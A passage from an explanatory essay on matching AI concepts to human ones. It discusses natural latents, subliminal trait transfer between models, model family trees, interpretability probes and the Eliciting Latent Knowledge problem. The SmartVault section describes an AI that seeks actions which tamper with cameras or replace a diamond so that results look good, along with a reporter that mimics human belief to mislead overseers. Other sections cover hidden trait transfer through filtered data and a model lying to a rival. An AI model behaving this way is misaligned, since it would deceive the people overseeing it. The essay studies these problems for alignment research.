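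On another task, the principal components scored higher than the autoencoder's features. GPT-2 read five words followed by a repeat of the first, and the shared concept was which of fifty words had been repeated. The autoencoder's features picked out single words, such as "gym" or "pen", while each principal component split the list into two broad groups. With only four features allowed, the broad groups carried more information. Kirchner showed that the score can distinguish useful features from useless ones, but he noted that he had not tested the objectivity theorem. That test would require training two autoencoders from different seeds and checking whether concepts translate between them.

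### Who divides the data into parts?

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. If they put the two colours in the beetle example in one part and the two lengths in the other, the parts are independent, so only a constant is recoverable from both. The colour of the nest is then no longer a natural latent, although the data are the same.

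This assumption replaces the choice of coordinates that troubled the pheneticists. Alice can use any units or axes within each part, but she can't mix information between the parts, so somebody must still set the limits of the equivalence group.

A reader raised a related objection in comments on one of Wentworth's posts about natural latents, arguing that a definition of "dog" should not require someone to have already collected the dogs. The reader added that appealing to clusters doesn't help, because choosing fur, barking and genomes as the features to compare already requires knowing what dogs are like.

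Wentworth replied that two definitions can refer to each other without being empty. The equations *y* = 2*x* and *x* = *y*/2 are equivalent, so they leave *x* and *y* open. The equations *y* = 2*x* and *x* = 6 − *y* also refer to each other, but they have one solution, *x* = 2 and *y* = 4. Clustering uses two equations of the second kind. One assigns animals to clusters based on the clusters' properties, and the other computes those properties from each cluster's members. Fitting a mixture of Gaussians works this way.

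This is a convincing answer about which animals are dogs, but Wentworth agreed that the choice of features is a separate matter. He expected many different choices to produce much the same clusters. Sokal and Sneath had hoped for the same thing when they predicted that classifying larvae and classifying adults would give the same groups. Wentworth's expectation, like theirs, is an empirical claim that may hold for dogs and fail for mosquitoes.

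Demski acknowledges the same limit in condensation. He writes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, so he prefers to think of the given variables as questions that interest somebody. Kirchner's results illustrate how much this choice can matter. He used word positions as his variables and found that they shared almost nothing in random passages from the web. He thought phrases and clauses might work better, because the same kind of word can appear in different positions from one passage to the next.

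Another problem for redundancy is that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. Larger pieces of tissue reveal the animal because they contain DNA, but a precisely engineered machine might have no small piece that reveals what the whole is doing. Wentworth acknowledged this as an open problem and suggested requiring instead that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms reveal the animal. This requirement fails as it stands, because one can hide information so that any 2 percent of the parts together reveal it but a single part reveals nothing. He thought limiting how much information one part may hold could exclude such cases.

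### Agents that know different things

The theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it also assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about the rest of the world, so the assumption is milder than it sounds, but it is still strong when one agent is a person and the other is a much more capable AI system.

Suppose Bob has examined the coin and knows that its bias is 0.7. The two batches are already independent for him, so he does not need a latent variable for the bias. A constant mediates in his model, and Alice's variable is not a function of a constant, so the theorem gives no translation even though Bob knows more about the bias than Alice does. The number 0.7 is part of his background knowledge. Demski makes the same point about condensation, where the bias appears as a latent only if it is unknown.

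In theory, one could compare the agents as they were before Bob examined the coin, but a trained neural network doesn't come with a record of what it would have predicted had it known less. Researchers might instead look for observations about which the person and the network are equally uncertain, and apply the theorem only to those. The theorem may then not cover the concepts that matter most, since a more capable system is likely to be useful or dangerous where its predictions differ from people's.

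### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Both theories build on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on certain compact summaries of the world. A standard example is a gas. Its particles move chaotically, so almost everything one can predict about its later state depends on its pressure, temperature and volume.

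In a published conversation with Wentworth, another researcher objected that pressure is useful only to someone who cares about large-scale patterns, and not to someone who cares about the position of one particle. Wentworth answered that such a person still couldn't do better than pressure, temperature and volume, because predicting where the particle will be much later would take impossibly precise measurements. But he agreed that what an observer can measure affects which summaries are natural, so an observer with different senses could have different ones.

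Wentworth doubted that this would matter much in practice. People cannot see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras. An agent that does not yet know what it will need, like a player who learns the winning condition only late in a game, benefits from learning many general concepts and picking up new ones quickly. He thought that even if an AI system came to care about some odd arrangement of molecules, people could understand the concept once they paid attention to it.

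That is a good reason to think capable minds can learn one another's concepts, but a weaker reason to think they already use the same ones, and it doesn't help anyone find the concept inside a network. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective, and prefers to look for what different agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that Eisenstat's own mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents.

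### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, before either theory had reached the form described here. He shared the hope behind it. Energy seemed to him a concept that even a superintelligence must use to predict how a gas behaves, and he wanted to know whether this was at all true of "tree" and "window". But he thought the theorems did not support what Wentworth said about them in English.

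One of those theorems described which information survives over long distances, and it needed infinitely many variables. Soares found a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones, and objected that real things, such as windows, are finite in number. Another theorem was about when a few numbers can summarise a large body of data. Soares argued that it assumed such a summary existed, when the interesting question was why the world so often allows one. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap, and later wrote that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

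The 2025 theorem answers the first objection because it works for two observations, has a short proof and measures its errors in bits. The second objection still applies. Redundancy is an assumption that small parts of the world reveal the same variable, and Wentworth and Lorell say that many distributions have no natural latent. In their examples, such as gases and biased dice, scientists already knew the right variable.

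Soares also guessed that any definition loose enough to cover windows would count a great many abstractions as natural, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. Neither theory resolves this. A commenter on another of Wentworth's posts made a similar point about values, saying that "good" and "seems good but is actually bad" may both be natural abstractions. Likewise, "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" could both be natural latents, over different sets of observations, and a network might represent either or both.

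## Shared origin, shared mechanism and the test of a concept match

If "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" can both be natural latents, a researcher can't use the translation theorems to determine which of them a network represents. Biologists comparing two similar organs can also ask where each one came from. Concepts in AI systems have histories too, though more than one process could correspond to descent.

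### How a model comes by a concept

The closest parallel to descent is the copying of weights, the adjustable values that training sets. Developers seldom train a new model from nothing. They usually copy an existing one and train the copy further, which they call fine-tuning. Whatever the parent used to represent dogs is still there in the copy, perhaps slightly altered. (Except where a source makes them, the comparisons with biology here are inferences.)

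A second route is human text, which records how people use the word "dog". The model has to develop its own way of predicting that record. The human concept helped to cause the model's concept, but training didn't copy any part of anyone's brain, so the process is more like a child learning a word than an animal inheriting a limb.

A model may also reach a concept independently. A network trained only on unlabelled photographs might separate dogs from cats because the animals look different. Its match with the human concept would then be convergent.

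Details that could easily have been different help to tell these routes apart. Any good model of electricity probably needs something like charge, so two systems could arrive at it separately. But an AI model that treats the tomato as a vegetable in recipes and a fruit in botany almost certainly learned this from people.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They told a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then showed the same preference, which the researchers called subliminal learning. This occurred mainly when teacher and student were copies of the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through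 Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) explains a theoretical reason to expect this. Under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

The effect can be large but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number lists per animal. One model, Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in 50.4 percent after training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. The figure was only 12.9 percent when the researchers asked the questions without the opening instruction that had accompanied the numbers in training. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers trained in place of the model's own. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues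 later obtained it that way in a small model called Pythia.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shared base model matters. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, which makes it favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers this particular model picks. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the altered choice of numbers. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it favour cats. In an unrelated model, those numbers may have no connection to cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

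Tang and colleagues varied how closely related the models were. They compared students trained on numbers from teachers with an animal preference to control students trained on numbers from a model without that preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
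| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a model of another design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would rarely put more than about 4 percent of students above every control, so some of the preference passes between unrelated models. But reordering the training data alone cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. So two models can share a maker, design, starting weights and data and still not be close relatives in this sense. In the OLMo family, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights, so the text may be a kind of common ancestor.

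A shared origin mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Under this training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. The likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities cover animal names, which mean the same in both models. Leaving these names out of the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

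A student model may not acquire exactly its teacher's trait, even when both have the same base model. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, used only such pairs and measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, a closely related answer did. Shared weights are therefore a good reason to look in a copy for a concept already found in its parent, but the concept's boundary may differ in the copy.

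### Family trees of models

Biologists use family trees to distinguish inherited similarities from convergent ones, and researchers have begun to build similar trees for language models. *LLM DNA* (2025) measured how differently models behave and applied neighbour joining, a tree-building method that does not assume equal rates of change. The resulting tree generally matched the known order of development, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3, even though the method did not use release dates.

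A tree based on behaviour has the pheneticists' problem, because models can behave alike without being related. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, therefore compared the models' weights. The method keeps only quantities that stay the same when somebody rewrites a model in other coordinates without changing what it computes. It then expresses them in terms of word pieces that all the models share, and measures the angle between the spaces that two models' layers span. The angle is 0 for copies and close to a right angle (1.571 radians) for independent models.

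| Relationship | Median distance by weights | Median distance by behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Student that imitates another model's outputs, and that model | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Independent models from the same company | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Independent models from different companies | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Models that one company trains separately behave alike, presumably because the company reuses its data and training methods, but their weights show no common descent. In a test with 117 models, neighbour joining recovered 35 of 49 documented families from the weights and 20 from behaviour. Both trees were built from distances, so the difference comes from the choice of characters. Weights are the better choice because those of separately trained models almost never match by chance.

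Evidence of shared origin in the weights can also fade. Two Pythia models that began with identical weights and learned from nearly identical text were 1.55 apart by the end of training. Ritch's method also missed a Llama model that its developers had cut down from a larger one and then trained heavily to imitate other models. Developers also sometimes merge several models into one. Ritch compares this to hybridization and gene transfer between bacteria, and concludes that "LLM lineages are not trees".

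The tree shows where a model's weights came from, but a given concept may have a different source. A model can inherit nearly all its weights from one parent and then learn a new concept from text that another model wrote. As with bacteria, a single tree may not show the origin of every trait.

### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

Knowing a concept's origin would not settle what it now stands for. A flipper, for example, is a foreleg by descent but no longer works like one. Checking whether the model's concept and the human one agree on known cases may also fail, for reasons described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification.

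Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera's pictures and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the video correctly, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone.

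To get at this information, the designers add a reporter, an extra network that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault. A human simulator instead predicts what a person would believe after watching the forecast video.

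The translator and the simulator give the same answer to every training question, so training does not favour the translator. If the people who write the answers make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

Convergence in organisms is similar. Fast swimming favours a streamlined body regardless of the anatomy inside it, just as training favours correct answers to the training questions regardless of how they are produced. Nothing in the sea searches for situations in which dolphins and sharks differ. The AI case is worse in this respect, because the SmartVault searches for actions whose results look good, and this search may lead straight to the cases where the two reporters disagree.

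Christiano and colleagues first tried to fix the problem with better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the true answers. But a reporter could still do well on this data by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick a human might think of. AI assistants could teach people more science, but training a predictor may uncover facts more efficiently than any process that also explains them. People could also adopt whatever model of the world forecasts best, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

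They then looked for some internal difference that training could penalize. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so it might be more complex than the translator. But the translator gets more complex as the predictor does, and may become more complex than the simulator. Another idea was to penalize reporters that wait for the final video forecast, since a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has settled either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is would be faster than the translator, but wrong if the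 robber then steals the diamond.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could describe one plausible predictor that defeated it, and they did not claim that real predictors work that way. But the underlying problem is more general. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) require that translating a model's inputs and then reasoning like a human give the same result as letting the model compute and then translating its output. They point out that success on a sample doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, and that checking every case is infeasible, since even a grid of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states.

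### Features left out of the match

Since nobody can check every case, researchers need to choose cases and measurements that would expose a false match. Suppose they search the vault's predictor for a variable that stands for "the diamond is in the vault". They have 1,000 recordings, each labelled yes or no by people who watched the video. Variable P agrees with the labels on all 1,000, and variable Q on only 990, so P looks like the better match.

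The pedestal also contains a heat probe, which can distinguish diamond from glass because diamond conducts heat far better. Nobody used its readings to make the labels. On the ten recordings where Q disagrees with the labels, the probe detected glass, because the owner had put out a copy while a jeweller cleaned the diamond. Q agrees with the probe on all 1,000 recordings, and P agrees with it on 990. P apparently stands for what a viewer would believe, so it matched every label, including the ten where the viewers were mistaken.

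A fair comparison of "mammal" with "finned swimmer" likewise had to use features that defined neither category. But a new feature helps only where it differs from the old labels. Without the ten days of glass, the probe could not have separated P from Q. The probe also does not show whether Q stands for the diamond or for the probe's own signal, because the two have agreed in every recording so far.

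### Cases outside the training range

Researchers can separate two explanations that have always agreed by creating a case where they differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) does this with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the true bit to an ally and the other bit to a rival. Jayabahu fitted a linear probe to detect the true bit from the model's activations on ally trials. On these trials the true bit is also the answer the game requires, so the probe might have learned to detect either one.

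The score for such a probe is the chance that it ranks a random example labelled 1 above a random example labelled 0, so guessing gives 0.5. On rival trials, the probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the truth and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the required answer, since the two are opposites there. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied. In another model, two probes that were perfect on ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

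The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and it may only have decoded a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. Even so, the experiment shows unusually clearly that a perfect match on known cases can reverse on new ones.

Less artificial tests give mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for truthfulness generally fail on new tasks, because each task has its own direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning, and concluded that the difference between how models represent true and false statements depends on superficial resemblance to familiar text. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary factual statements.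 A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them. This is good evidence that a general direction exists, but that probe was not tested on a kind of data missing from its training.

The researchers could stage a theft from the vault by removing the diamond, playing an old video through the camera and sending a false signal from the heat probe. The predictor receives the commands that do all this, so it has the information it needs. If Q stands for the diamond's presence, it should now be "no", and if Q stands for the probe's signal, it should be "yes".

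Even if Q is "no", it might represent what a well-informed person would conclude rather than what is true, because people devised this theft and understand how it works. A theft that exploits physics nobody knows would distinguish the two, but the researchers can't stage one.

### Changing the variable

A different approach is to change the variable and see what else changes. Researchers often do this within causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given simple algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for adding three numbers is to add the first two, store the result, and then add the third. Researchers look for the part of the network that holds the stored result. They run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace that part's activations with those from 4 + 5 + 6. The stored result should now be 9 instead of 3, so the network should answer 12. The share of such swaps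 that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Blank and colleagues' study of subliminal learning used a similar swap. They took a student that had learned to love cats and replaced its activations along one direction with those of the original model. This removed more than half of the cat-loving behaviour, so the direction was a large part of the cause but not all of it. (They replaced the activations because simply deleting them could have put the network in a state it never normally reaches.)

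Suppose the diamond is in the vault, the camera is playing an old video, and the researchers switch Q from "yes" to "no". If Q stands for the diamond, the predictor should forecast that a guard who opens the vault will find an empty pedestal, but its forecast of the old video should stay the same. If Q stands for the probe's signal or for somebody's belief, the forecast of what the guard finds should not change. This test can also rule out the well-informed person's belief, which the staged theft could not.

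| Result | If the variable stands for the diamond | If it stands for the probe's signal | If it stands for a viewer's belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with viewers' labels | 990 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Agreement with the heat probe | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Value during the staged theft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switching it changes what the guard finds | Yes | No | No |

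So far Q has been a single variable that the researchers can switch directly. In a real network it would be spread over many units, and they would need a map from the activations to Q and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map may be any reversible function, every network can be matched perfectly to every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The map can be flexible enough to carry out the algorithm's computation itself.

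They confirmed this with untrained language models, which had random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models could not do the task, yet flexible maps reached 100 percent intervention accuracy.

Most studies avoid this result by allowing only linear maps. But this assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is strong evidence that they don't store some concepts that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits less well and a complex one that fits better. This is the same problem as choosing the equivalence group, because somebody has to decide which changes of coordinates to allow.

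Interventions are still useful despite the theorem. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, so the map's complexity is also evidence. Researchers can fix the form of the map in advance, test it on new inputs, and try the same procedure on a network with random weights. If the random network scores as well, the match is not evidence of a shared concept.

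Christiano and colleagues considered testing the reporter by altering the predictor. Changing how the predictor represents the diamond, but not its video forecasts, should make a direct translator give nonsensical answers, while a human simulator would answer as before. A reporter that works with many altered predictors is therefore suspect. Their counterexample is a simulator that has memorized what the original predictor looks like and gives nonsensical answers with any other, as a direct translator would.

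### Does the right translation come by default?

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on and reading off the answer may be the most natural way to give it. Some alignment researchers compare the worry about human simulators to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method does better than any other across all possible problems. Those theorems have hardly limited machine learning, because real problems are far more orderly than the full range of possible ones.

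The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker. Learning methods have succeeded on many new photographs and sentences where somebody could check the answers, but there are few such successes on questions that nobody could check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls the gap between the two reporters "empirical rather than purely theoretical", and cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right. These findings suggest that there is knowledge to translate, but they do not show that ordinary training would find the translator.

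A model trained on human writing makes the question harder. It may have learned a good concept of diamonds from the text, but the same text taught it to predict what people say and believe. The model would then already contain most of what either reporter needs.

Other researchers doubt that any automatic method could be guaranteed to find the right translation. They imagine a method that learns from easy cases, never classifies a diamond as safe when it isn't, and always settles at least a few cases beyond those it learned from. Its new answers could then be added to the training data, and repeating the process might settle every case, including those that depend on human values, even though the original data contained only simple facts about diamonds. This seems absurd, so they suspect that no such method exists, but they have not managed to prove it.

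Critics pointed out that repetition can't produce information that the first data set lacked. The process might also go on forever without reaching the hard cases, for example if each round settled only trivial variants of the cases before it. Small errors would also accumulate. If each round has an independent 99 percent chance of being free of mistakes, the chance that all of a hundred rounds are is only about 37 percent.

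These objections don't remove the doubt about values. If surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would still be a perfectly good diamond. Whether the change matters depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, and examples of ordinary dogs may not reveal that.

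One answer is that the method needn't settle every case. Christiano and colleagues count only clear errors about plain facts as failures, and a reporter could answer "unclear" to the rest. A cautious system would choose plans that leave the diamond clearly in the vault. But the reporter must still identify which cases are unclear, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have called the dog healthy.
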